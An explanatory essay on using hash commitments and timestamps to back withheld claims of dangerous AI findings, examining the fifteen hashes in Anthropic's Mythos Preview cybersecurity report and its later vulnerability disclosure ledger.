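# Commit-and-reveal protocols for dangerous findings that AI developers withhold

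## How a sealed record can back a claim of danger

A commit-and-reveal protocol lets someone prove later what they knew earlier. They compute a short value from a secret document and publish the value, which fixes the document's content as of that day. When they later show the document, anyone who sees it can recompute the value and check that the text hasn't changed. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, includes an example from before computers. Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as a scrambled string of letters and later unscrambled it into a Latin sentence, so that he could claim priority without having given the discovery away.

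Some AI developers now need to show that a finding is dangerous without revealing it, much as Galileo needed to show that he had made a discovery first without revealing it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for public release. Roughly 50 organisations got access instead, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that no major developer had held back a model as too dangerous since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and that some security experts did not accept the most alarming claims. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* dismissed the claims in its headline. The article granted that keeping the details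 back made some sense, but complained that this also made the findings hard to gauge.

When a developer claims a dangerous finding but withholds the evidence, outsiders must either trust a company that may profit from seeming powerful or risk ignoring a real warning. Publishing the evidence would settle whether the claim is true, but it might also help an attacker. A sealed record partly solves this problem. Outsiders still have to trust the developer to some extent today, but the developer can no longer change its account of what it had found.

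### Hashes, commitments and the trouble with short secrets

The usual tool is a hash function, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) as a function on binary data whose output has a fixed length. The input is called the message, and the output is called the digest or hash value. SHA3-256, one of the functions in the standard, produces a 256-bit digest (64 hexadecimal characters) whether the message is one word or a thousand pages. In its standard for an older family of hash functions, NIST calls such algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given digest, or two different messages that produce the same one. Any change to the message will almost certainly change the digest.

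A published value that fixes a secret document in this way is called a commitment. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning that the value does not reveal the document, and binding, meaning that the person who made it cannot later match it to a different document. Opening a commitment means handing over the document so that someone can check it against the value, in public or before a restricted group.

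A bare hash is not hiding when the document is predictable. Suppose a lab tests a model on some dangerous task, hashes the sentence "the model scored N percent", where N is a whole number from 0 to 100, and publishes the digest. A reader who knows the wording can hash all 101 possible sentences on a laptop and find the matching digest in well under a second. This works even if the hash function is secure, because there are so few possible secrets. A longer document does not help if most of it is boilerplate. A forty-page report on a standard template with one blank has only as many versions as the blank has possible entries.

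The remedy is a nonce, a long random string that the lab adds to the document before hashing. Write m for the sentence, r for a nonce of 256 random bits and H for the hash function. The lab computes

c = H(m ‖ r),

where ‖ means that r follows directly after m. It publishes c and keeps both m and r. The guesser must now try each of the 101 sentences with each of 2^256 nonces, a number with 78 digits. A machine computing 10^24 hashes a second would need more than 10^47 years to get through them. Even then the search would probably not reveal the score. If H behaves like a random function, each of the 100 wrong sentences has about a 63 percent chance of matching c with some nonce or other, so the guesser would end up with dozens of candidate scores and no way to choose between them.

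If wrong sentences can match c, then false openings exist, and the commitment is binding only if the lab can't find one. NIST rates SHA3-256 at 256 bits of strength against someone trying to match a digest that is already fixed, which means around 2^256 attempts. But a lab that plans its fraud in advance has an easier job. It can look for any two sentence-and-nonce pairs that share a digest (a collision), publish that digest, and pick which score to reveal later. The rating against collisions is 128 bits, or about 3 × 10^38 attempts, which is still far too many to be feasible. This is the rating that matters here, because the lab chooses both documents.

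The fraud is practical with a weaker hash function, as three cryptographers demonstrated. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the result correctly. They said they would publish only the prediction's hash and keep the prediction itself secret until after the vote, so as not to influence voters. They used MD5, an older function that de Weger described as "not safe anymore" in *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president*, an announcement by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked. A blog post from the same month, *2008 election correctly predicted* (2007), explains that the three had built twelve documents with the same MD5 value, each naming a different person, so they could reveal whichever one named the winner. A developer that picks its own hash function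 could do the same with test scores, so the rules of a protocol have to name the function.

The nonce also needs looking after. If the lab loses it, nobody can open the commitment. If it leaks, the 101 guesses work again.

### Dating the record

A developer can put any date beside a digest on its own website. An independent timestamp provides evidence of the date that does not depend on the developer's records. Haber and Stornetta (1991) set out the basic designs in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. They begin with what they call a digital safety-deposit box, in which a client sends the document to a service that records the date and keeps a copy. However, the service can read the document and could lose it. If the client sends only the hash, the service cannot read the document and need not store anything. It adds the date to the hash, digitally signs the result and returns it as a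 certificate.

The service might still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta address this by linking the certificates. Each one includes data from the certificate before it, so to back-date a document, the service would have to work the document's hash into later certificates that other clients already hold. The only remaining way to cheat is to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used this method since 1995 and has printed the chain's current hash in the *New York Times*. Surety can't later replace a printed hash, because nobody can recall every copy of a newspaper.

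A simpler arrangement accepts a trusted third party. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify an authority that receives a hash, attaches the time and signs. It must not examine the hash beyond checking its length, and it should refuse hash functions that it knows to be weak. It must also leave the requester's identity out of the timestamp, so the timestamp is no evidence of whose document it was. A lab that wants credit, or a public that wants accountability, needs the lab's name inside the sealed document or in a separate register. (The specification has a "nonce" too, but that one only lets the client check that a reply is fresh. It hides nothing.)

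Timestamps have two limits that matter for dangerous findings. First, as Haber and Stornetta point out, a stamp shows only that a document has not been back-dated. The document may be much older than its stamp, so a lab that withheld an alarming result for a year before sealing it would still get a valid certificate. Second, if someone breaks the hash function, every stamp that relied on it comes into doubt. Stamping the old certificates again with a sounder function before the break prevents this, but if a finding stays sealed for decades, someone must be responsible for doing it.

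### What a valid opening proves

If the lab now opens its commitment by releasing the sentence "the model scored 62 percent" and the nonce, a reader can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A match shows that the document existed by the date on the stamp and has not changed since. Haber and Stornetta, in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, describe such a document as having existed "in exactly its current form" at the stated time.

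A matching hash is no evidence that the model scored 62 percent, because a false statement can be hashed as easily as a true one. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish some mathematical claims about a hidden document without revealing it, but for most hazards, someone competent has to read the document and test what it describes. The match also doesn't show whether a score of 62 percent is dangerous, which depends on how hard the test was and what people could already do without the model.

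The lab could also mislead by omission, which is subtler. It could have made 101 commitments, one for each possible score, each with its own nonce and an honest timestamp, and opened only the one that suited it. Participants in the LessWrong discussion anticipated this. One compares it to posting ten letters to yourself with ten different predictions and burning those that fail, and another advises showing people that you have not sealed every possible answer. Knowing how many commitments the lab has made helps with this problem, which better cryptography for each commitment cannot fix. Haber and Stornetta suggest that a company enter the hash of each day's documents in a log and have the log timestamped, so that a destroyed document leaves a visible gap (hash trees are a more compact way to commit to many documents at once). However, a test that the lab never entered in the log leaves no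 gap.

The lab has put its name to a specific, dated statement, and if that statement was false, somebody may be able to show it later. This is worth something only if the record is eventually opened, and when it can be opened safely depends on the kind of finding it contains.

### Three kinds of finding

Some findings are flaws that someone can fix. A bug in an operating system is most dangerous before a patch exists and becomes less dangerous as users install it, so the obvious rule is to reveal the details after the fix. Anthropic adopted this rule in April 2026, when it published hashes of vulnerability details and promised the specifics "after a fix is in place". The rule needs a fallback date for flaws that nobody fixes.

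A test result about a particular model is different because there is nothing to patch and the result may not carry over to the next version. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, includes a checklist that covers whether the developer tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the reported numbers come from a model other than the released one. It also lists hashes of unpublished test plans among the ways to support a result when full release is impossible. A commitment to a test result should therefore include a weight hash (a hash of the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) to identify which model the claim is about. The natural trigger for the reveal is the model's release or a set date. The developer can reveal only part of the record, since the score is usually harmless but the test questions and the model's answers may not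 be.

Developers' existing promises do not include sealed records of their findings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy of the time 90 percent for sharing evaluation results with relevant parties but 50 percent for replication by third parties, which the policy did not require. Under that policy, the public would get only summaries with the sensitive details removed. A developer writes such a summary after seeing the results. If it sealed the full results first, an auditor could later check the summary against them.

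Some knowledge, such as a workable recipe for a pathogen, stays dangerous indefinitely because no patch can make it safe. The LessWrong discussion began with people who hold ideas about building artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) that they think too hazardous to publish, and the questioner asked about messages that decrypt themselves after a set number of years. That may suit a forecast that events will overtake anyway, but a pathogen recipe would still be dangerous when it became public. The developer has to open such a record only to a restricted group, after a trigger such as a legal dispute or the appearance of the same result elsewhere. The public then has to rely on the group's word that the document matched the original commitment.

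Some findings are hard to classify. An attack on devices that nobody will ever update exploits a flaw that is fixable in principle, but because the flaw will stay unfixed, the attack is much closer to the pathogen case.

### Four questions for any scheme

A credible arrangement has to settle what the developer commits to, who may open the commitment, what triggers the opening, and who keeps the register of commitments. The hash of a working attack backs a far stronger claim than the hash of one sentence describing it. By default, whoever holds the document and the nonce may open the commitment. That is normally the developer, who may also choose never to open it. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a patch or a product launch, constrains the developer in a way that "when we judge it safe" does not. Without a register that lists every commitment and its outcome, a developer can quietly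 drop the ones that turned out badly.

The fourth question involves two different jobs that are easy to confuse. A registrar records that a commitment exists, when the developer made it and whether it was ever opened. A custodian holds the withheld material or the keys to it. Haber and Stornetta's safety-deposit box is a custodian, whereas their hash-only service does a registrar's work and never sees the document. A registrar cannot leak material it does not have, so almost any organization with a reputation for keeping honest records could do the job. A custodian needs secure storage and people who can be trusted near the material, and each new custodian adds a place from which someone can steal it. But if the developer refuses to open the commitment, loses the nonce or goes bankrupt, a registrar can only note that the date has passed, while a custodian can still produce the document.

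## Fifteen hashes in Anthropic's Mythos Preview report

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical account of the flaws the model had found. They reported that over 99 percent of those flaws still had no patch. They therefore described a few patched flaws in full, printed hashes of fifteen documents about others, and gave only totals and general descriptions for the rest.

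Outsiders can check the full descriptions, including one of a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing server. Anthropic also had the model write attacks on Linux flaws that other people had found and fixed more than a year earlier, and explained two of these attacks step by step. But Anthropic wrote that the attacks on new flaws it could discuss were the simplest ones and didn't show the model's limits. The evidence for its stronger claims was in the documents it withheld.

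### What the hashes covered

Seven of the fifteen documents are written reports, and the other eight are proofs of concept, meaning code that demonstrates a flaw. Some flaws have both, so the fifteen documents probably cover twelve findings.

| Subject | Sealed documents | When Anthropic said it would open them |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | 2 proofs of concept | "In the future" |
| A virtual machine monitor (software that runs several simulated computers on one real one) | 1 proof of concept | When it could discuss the flaw, which it expected to be soon |
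| FreeBSD attack that gives an ordinary user full control | 1 report, 1 proof of concept | After the disclosure process |
| Linux attacks that give an ordinary user full control | 2 reports, 2 proofs of concept | "In the future" |
| Logic error in the Linux kernel | 1 report | After a patch |
| Bypass of a phone's lock screen | 1 proof of concept | After a fix |
| Remote attack that crashes an operating system | 1 proof of concept | After a fix |
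| Flaws in cryptography libraries | 3 reports | In line with its disclosure policy |

A proof of concept is not always a working attack. The model failed to turn the flaw in the virtual machine monitor into a functional exploit, so the hashed proof of concept for that flaw presumably only triggers it.

Many of the public claims covered far more than the sealed documents did. Carlini and colleagues said that the model had found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, but they sealed two browser attacks. They had nearly a dozen Linux attacks that chained several flaws together, and apparently sealed two. They also described attacks on most other major operating systems and ways to log in to web applications without a password, but few of these had a hash.

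The largest claim had no hash either. The authors said they had identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". This was partly a projection from 198 of the model's reports that human reviewers had checked. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. The authors reasoned that if the rest were similar, Anthropic held over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But they also said they sent the highest-severity bugs to reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been typical.

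Anthropic could have hashed a complete list of its findings, with a nonce, and published that single hash. This would have committed it to a number of findings on 7 April without telling attackers anything about them, and an auditor could later have counted how many survived review. Anthropic later did something similar by opening a public ledger with a separate hash for each finding.

### Could Anthropic swap a document?

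The fifteen digests come from SHA3-224, which produces shorter digests than SHA3-256. Carlini and colleagues say they rely on its pre-image resistance, meaning nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to a document that produces it. This is the right property for keeping a flaw secret. They add that "for similar reasons" Anthropic cannot later reveal a different document with the same hash.

The conclusion is right, but it depends on how hard it is to find a collision, because a developer planning a swap chooses both documents. Finding a collision can be easier than reversing a hash. Nobody has a practical way to recover a document from its MD5 digest, yet the twelve election predictions all have the same MD5 digest.

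SHA3-224 has about 112 bits of strength against collisions. This is half the length of its digest because n documents form about n²/2 pairs, so a matching pair should turn up after roughly 2^112 documents. That is about 5 × 10^33 attempts, 65,536 times fewer than for SHA3-256. The imaginary machine from the earlier example, which computes 10^24 hashes a second, would need about 165 years. A swap is therefore not a realistic worry here, although a longer digest would be better for records that must stay sealed for decades.

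The Mythos Preview report does not mention a nonce. A vulnerability report or a program needs one much less than a one-line test score does, because a guesser would have to reproduce the whole text, including every line break. But if Anthropic hashed exactly the report that it sent to a software maintainer, the maintainer can hash their own copy and see which of the fifteen digests matches. This does no harm, since the maintainer already knows about the flaw, and it could help, because the maintainer could then publicly confirm that the digest corresponds to a real report.

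In a footnote, Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". A reader can rule out empty files if Anthropic added no nonce, because an empty file always has the same SHA3-224 digest, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the fifteen begins that way. But like any hash, these don't prove what the files do contain.

### The date on the hashes

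The report does not mention an independent timestamp either, so readers must rely on Anthropic's own website for the date of the commitments. The company edited the post on 9 April and said this was to update the list of authors. There is no sign that it changed a hash.

An archived copy of Anthropic's post can partly replace a timestamp if a third party made it, but it shows only that the hashes existed by the day it was made. A copy from 17 July 2026 has all fifteen hashes. The stored text of an earlier copy, from 23 May, has the appendix headings but not the hashes beneath them, so anyone relying on an archived copy has to check that it includes the hashes.

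The copy must also predate the flaw's public disclosure. Otherwise the developer could have written its supposedly secret report from the public advisory. The 17 July copy is too late to show that Anthropic knew in advance about anything patched and announced in April. A copy of the page saved on 7 April could show this for most of the hashes, and quite possibly somebody saved one. A signed timestamp from an outside authority would have removed the need for such a copy.

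### When the documents fell due

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once it had completed its disclosure process for the flaw, and no later than "90 plus 45 days" after it reported the flaw to the affected party. This is a version of the disclosure window that security researchers commonly use to give someone time to fix a reported flaw before it becomes public. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April 2026, the 135 days ended on 20 August.

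This outer limit sets a fallback date for flaws that nobody fixes. But the authors attached different conditions to some of the hashes. For example, they said they would release the Linux logic error "once it has been patched", which might never happen. They did not say which wording takes precedence.

The bigger weakness is that Anthropic controls when the 135 days begin. They start when it reports a flaw, and it reports many flaws only after human reviewers have reviewed them. A flaw has no deadline while it waits for review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the delay comes from overworked reviewers or from reluctance. Anthropic also did not print the report dates for the fifteen hashes, so a reader in April could not calculate when any of them was due. It could have printed the report date beside each hash and, for flaws it had not yet reported, a deadline for reporting them.

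Anthropic's general disclosure policy gives it still more leeway over when to publish details. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity found that in one passage Anthropic promised details after 90 days or on the release of a patch, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch. The policy also allowed a 14-day extension for a maintainer who was making progress, and let Anthropic adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. The April promise included none of these exceptions, but it referred to the same process.

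Anthropic has promised to replace each hash with a link, but a reader needs the original hash to check the document. If Anthropic removes the hash from the page, the reader has to find an older copy of the page.

### What became of the hashes

On 17 July all fifteen hashes were still in the post. Anthropic had not replaced any with a link, although at least three of the flaws they referred to had probably become public by then.

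The clearest candidate is a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the report whose hash begins 05fe117f concerned a critical flaw, made public that same morning, that let an attacker bypass certificate authentication. (A certificate is the file a website presents to prove its identity.) Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) describes a Botan flaw published on 7 April under the title "certificate authentication bypass". Botan accepted a certificate if it had the same name as one it trusted, without checking that the two were the same certificate, so an attacker could copy the name of a trusted authority onto a forged certificate and impersonate any website to a program that used Botan.

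The match is not certain. MITRE's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) lists the publication time as 21:12 UTC, which is afternoon in California, although Botan's developers had released the patch a day earlier. Anthropic also rates the Botan flaw as high rather than critical, and its ledger includes a critical certificate forgery flaw in another library, wolfSSL, that would also fit the description.

The second candidate is a pair of FreeBSD flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The pair fits the report and proof of concept whose hashes begin aab85612 and aa4aff22. FreeBSD (2026) announced a fix for one flaw on 21 April and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". FreeBSD fixed the other flaw that day with the same credit. Anthropic had several FreeBSD reports in progress in April, so the sealed documents could concern a different flaw.

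The hash beginning b63304b2 is for a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, which is probably Amazon's Firecracker. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database dated 7 April, describes a Firecracker flaw that could let a virtual machine write outside its permitted memory, crash the monitor and possibly run code on the physical machine underneath. Carlini and colleagues had described their flaw in nearly the same terms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, thanked Anthropic for reporting the Firecracker flaw.

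Anthropic published its own details of the Botan and FreeBSD flaws in the ledger on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, it had sent the Botan report on 27 March, so the 135-day limit fell on 9 August. *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src* gives 18 March for the FreeBSD report, so that limit fell on 31 July. If these are the flaws behind the April hashes, Anthropic published the details well within its outer limit.

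But doing so did not open the April commitments. Each ledger entry comes with a file for readers to check, and both files give their creation date as 14 May. They therefore cannot be the documents that Anthropic hashed in April, and each has a new digest from a different function, SHA3-512. The files include the text of Anthropic's emails to the maintainers, which may be what it hashed in April. Anyone can hash that text and compare the result with the April digests. A match would confirm this, but a mismatch would not rule it out, because one changed line break gives a different digest.

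The FreeBSD entry also omits the proof-of-concept exploit code, which was half of what Anthropic had sealed for FreeBSD. In his email to the maintainers, Carlini said he had attached two programs that each gave an unprivileged user full control of a standard FreeBSD system. Readers of the ledger who want a reproducer have to write to Anthropic.

Under the April wording, Anthropic should have replaced each hash as soon as the disclosure process for that flaw was complete. If the Botan and FreeBSD identifications are correct, the process was complete for those flaws by 2 June, and their hashes were still in place 45 days later. In that case Anthropic missed its promise, but the lapse was small because the substance of the reports was already public.

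Whether Anthropic opened any of the hashes after 17 July is unverified. They do not appear on the ledger's front page as it stood on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) or in the explanation of the ledger's hashes in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Two Linux flaws that give an ordinary user full control are now public on the ledger and could belong to the sealed Linux documents, but the April descriptions have too little detail to match them. The ledger covers only open-source software, so flaws in the phone and the closed-source operating system would not appear there. If Anthropic had reported those flaws by 7 April and had not opened the documents by 20 August, the documents are overdue.

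The hashes mattered least for the flaws that are easiest to trace. Botan's developers fixed the flaw in their software and published an advisory, so nobody needs a hash to believe it existed. The phone lock screen flaw is a better test of the hashes' value, because the manufacturer may fix it quietly and the April hash may be the only public trace of it.

### Sceptics and patches

The announcement came with what Schneier on Security called "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes", and some readers wanted to see records. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that only seven of the 244 pages in the model's system card (the developer's report on the model) dealt with the claim that it was too dangerous to release. Those seven pages mentioned no CVE, the catalogue number given to a publicly recorded flaw. Garrity thought it odd that Anthropic claimed thousands of severe flaws but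 named one CVE in its research. He searched the catalogue and, according to a daily.dev summary of a report in The Register, found 40 records that might be linked to Anthropic's researchers, and only one tied directly to Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model.

A low count was weak evidence at that point. Few findings would have a public record whether or not Anthropic was exaggerating, because nearly all of the real ones would still be inside the disclosure window. The count could become informative only as those windows closed.

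It is no longer plausible that Anthropic made up its findings, which was part of the criticism. FreeBSD, Amazon and Botan's developers all accepted reports from the company and changed their software, which they would hardly have done for invented flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 629 patched flaws among the 5,087 it had reported. It is still impossible to check how many it had found by 7 April, because it published hashes of only fifteen documents that day and the later total includes months of further searching.

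The patches also don't show whether Mythos Preview found the flaws. Anthropic's totals include findings by its other models. In the Botan email, Carlini wrote only that "an LLM found this bug". When the FreeBSD fixes appeared, the FreeBSD developer cracauer@ could not tell in *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude* whether they came from Mythos or a publicly available version of Claude. The website State of AI reported that the security firm Aisle had repeated the discoveries with older, cheaper public models. If this second-hand account is right, the ability to find these flaws was not a reason to withhold Mythos Preview in particular.

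Carlini and colleagues would probably not be much troubled by this, because their case for withholding the model depends more on its ability to write attacks than on its ability to find flaws. In one test, they gave two models flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed in the browser's next version. Opus 4.6, which was publicly available, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The attack programs are therefore the sealed documents most directly relevant to the danger.

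Even if Anthropic revealed those programs and they all matched their hashes, someone could run the code and confirm that it works but could not tell from it which model wrote it or how much help the model had. Carlini and colleagues say that for one browser attack the researchers worked with the model to make the result more severe. To back the claim about the model, Anthropic would also have had to seal the full log of each run and a weight hash identifying the model that produced it.

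## Anthropic's ledger of sealed vulnerability reports

Six weeks after printing the April hashes, Anthropic opened a public ledger with a separate hash for each flaw that its Claude models find in open-source software. When the ledger went online on 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, relayed these figures to a security mailing list the next day and explained that a "disclosed" flaw on the ledger is one that Anthropic has reported to the maintainers, though it may still be secret from everyone else.

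By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which Anthropic had opened at least 98. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those flaws. Unlike the one-off April hashes, the ledger is a standing system with written rules, and enough entries have passed through it to judge how well those rules work.

### What Anthropic seals

For each finding, Anthropic fills in a document in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. According to Anthropic, the fields include an identifier, the project, a title, the type of bug, the times of discovery and creation, and the flaw's location in a particular version of the source code. They also include a description, technical details, steps for reproducing the problem, and two severity ratings, one from Claude and one from an outside security firm if one checked the finding. Anthropic enters "null"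 in any field whose value it does not know or chooses not to commit.

The last field is a hash of the proof-of-concept attack program, so the document can contain a second commitment. Anthropic could publish the document and still withhold the program. If it later gave the program to a restricted group, they could check it against the published hash. This would suit many dangerous findings, where the description becomes harmless long before the working attack does.

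Before hashing the document, Anthropic sorts the fields alphabetically and removes the spaces between them, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then computes a SHA3-512 digest, which has 256 bits of collision resistance, compared with 112 for the April hashes. This makes it impractical to swap in a different document with the same digest.

### From hash to public report

An entry passes through three stages. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, outsiders see only the hash and a commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status "disclosed", the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the identifier, the project and the type of bug, and links the entry to a "finding card", which contains the report, a timeline, any public advisories and the JSON document.

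To verify an entry, a reader downloads the document from the card, computes its SHA3-512 digest and compares the result with the hash on the ledger. This takes a few seconds with standard software. Copying the text from the web page instead would probably produce a different hash, because Anthropic displays it with line breaks and spaces that are not in the hashed version. The reader also needs a copy of the hash saved before the reveal, preferably by somebody outside Anthropic. Without one, the check only shows that the document matches the hash currently on Anthropic's website.

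The first stage is a later improvement. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as covering flaws it had already reported. The ledger now also lists flaws Anthropic plans to report, so outsiders can see that a finding is waiting to be reported. They could not see this under the April promise.

### How much the hash covers

A match covers only what Anthropic put in the document, which is sometimes very little. One flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL caused programs to accept forged messages as genuine. Its card, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, includes a long technical analysis labelled as sealed at approval. But in the document behind the hash, the description and technical details are both null, and the only account of the flaw is a truncated title, "wolfssl evp chacha20 poly1305 poly1305 tag never verifi". The long analysis mentions a fix that wolfSSL merged on 6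 April, a day after the commitment date on the card, so Anthropic cannot have sealed that text on the date given.

Even the broken title is useful, because it names the library, the component and the mistake, and would be hard to write without knowing about the flaw. Other documents contain more. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* adds a one-sentence description, and Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XV1EVAMH · libreoffice* has a full paragraph explaining how a spreadsheet formula with 513 opening brackets makes the office software LibreOffice write past the end of its memory. The proof-of-concept field would be the most useful one for dangerous findings, but it is null in all three documents. It is also null in the documents for a flaw in how LibreOffice imports drawings (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8FZYKRTH · libreoffice/core*) and a flaw in the workflow software Temporal (Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE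 · temporalio/temporal* (2026)).

The document also has no field for the model that found the flaw. The cards credit Mythos Preview with four of these five findings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the formula flaw, but Anthropic could change any of those credits without changing the hash. Anthropic sent the formula flaw to LibreOffice on 7 May. Two weeks later, it said that its launch statistics reflected bugs found by Mythos Preview. If those statistics included the formula flaw, Anthropic attributed it to the wrong model, and readers could not have detected the error from the ledger.

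Other details on a card are just as imprecise. Anthropic says the security firm Ada Logics checked the drawing flaw, whereas LibreOffice's *CVE-2026-6039* (2026) credits Trail of Bits with the check. Perhaps both firms were involved. The hash can't resolve the discrepancy, because the sealed document doesn't name the firm.

It also contains no nonce, but the end of each identifier accidentally serves a similar purpose. The last eight characters look random, and Anthropic hides them until the reveal. The published identifiers draw on 32 different characters, which gives 32^8, or about 1.1 trillion, possible endings. The creation time adds less protection than it might seem to, because the two wolfSSL documents, the drawing flaw and the Temporal flaw all have creation times within 85 seconds of one another on 29 March, which suggests they were loaded in bulk. A guesser who knew that window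 and had every other field exactly right would need at most about 9 × 10^13 attempts. These would take 26 hours at a billion hashes a second, a realistic rate for one good graphics card.

The hard part is guessing every other field exactly, which means reproducing Anthropic's title word for word and usually a description as well, so the flaws are probably well hidden. But documents with only a title to guess are the least protected, and an extra field with a proper nonce would have removed the problem.

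### Scoring the severity ratings

So far, the ledger has been most useful as a test of how well Claude judges severity. While a company's findings are secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether it exaggerates them. But if the company seals its severity ratings, someone can score them later. When a firm revises its rating after the hash is computed, Anthropic shows the new rating on the card next to the sealed one.

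By November, Anthropic could compare the two ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's and the firms' ratings agree exactly in 88.0 percent of cases and are within one step of each other in 97.9 percent. But the firms rated 1,222 of the findings high, so a model that answered "high" every time would have matched them 65 percent of the time. When Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude gave the higher rating 169 times and the lower one 56 times.

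Claude's severity ratings are least reliable for critical flaws. Claude rated 302 findings critical, and the firms upheld 170 of those ratings, or 56 percent. Overall agreement has barely changed from the 89 percent behind Anthropic's April projection of over a thousand more critical flaws, but it is a poor guide to agreement on critical ratings. The firms rated 189 findings critical in total, so a count of critical flaws based on Claude's ratings would need to be reduced by more than a third.

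The hash cannot show that Claude's rating came before the firm's, or that the firm's reviewers hadn't seen it before they chose theirs, because both ratings are in the same document. Anthropic says that it records Claude's rating before any external review. There is no reason to doubt this, but a separate commitment to Claude's rating, published before the firm started work, would have proved it. The test is also limited because the firms work for Anthropic, and because the table leaves out the false alarms and the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported directly to maintainers without the same independent check.

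Maintainers are more independent judges, and they often give their ratings after Anthropic has sealed Claude's and the firm's. Claude's sealed rating for the formula flaw was critical, the firm's was high, and LibreOffice's was medium. Anthropic sealed a rating of critical for the Temporal flaw but listed it as low by November. Because of the hash, Anthropic can no longer claim that it had considered the flaw minor all along, which would be tempting for a company that wanted to look well calibrated.

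A table comparing Claude's ratings with the maintainers' would be a better test than the one Anthropic publishes, and anyone can build it from the opened entries. The comparison would still be imperfect. Anthropic reasonably objects that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have, and maintainers may also prefer a milder rating for their own software.

### The dates come from Anthropic

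At launch, Anthropic said the hashes let it prove that a finding existed and when the company had committed to it. An early introduction to the ledger appears to have gone further. According to the part that a news aggregator copied and attributed to Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger*, the hash was "published immediately as proof of possession" once an outside firm had validated a finding.

Neither statement was right for the early entries. By November, Anthropic had replaced the launch wording with a narrower claim that readers can check the details it publishes later against the hashes. It also warned that "Date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it.

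A card's commitment date can be weeks earlier than the creation time of the sealed document. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026) is the card for the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic described in full in April. The card gives a commitment date of 20 March, but the sealed document gives its own creation time as 14 May, 55 days later, so it cannot have existed when Anthropic supposedly committed to it. FreeBSD's records do prove that Anthropic knew about the flaw in March, because the FreeBSD developer markj (2026), in *rpcsec_gss*, wrote a fix on 24 March and credited Carlini with the report.

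Nobody outside Anthropic could have seen the hashes for some early entries while the documents were secret. For the wolfSSL flaw with the one-sentence description, Anthropic gives a commitment date of 7 May and a reveal date of 20 May, two days before the ledger opened.

The Temporal flaw shows why the date of a commitment matters. Temporal released a patch on 15 April, and Anthropic sent its report on 8 May, the same day as the commitment. The sealed document says that Anthropic discovered the flaw on 22 March. This may well be true, since two groups often find the same bug, but a sceptic could say that Claude found it by reading the patch. A hash published in March would have ruled that out, but this one is dated three weeks after the patch.

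The formula flaw is a better example. Its card lists a commitment date of 7 May, LibreOffice released the patch on 14 June, and Anthropic opened the entry on 8 July. If the hash was on the ledger at launch, it was public for 23 days before the patch. A copy of the ledger saved by an outsider in that period would prove that Anthropic had written its description before LibreOffice released the fix. Entries made since May can generally be proved the same way, provided that somebody keeps copies of the ledger.

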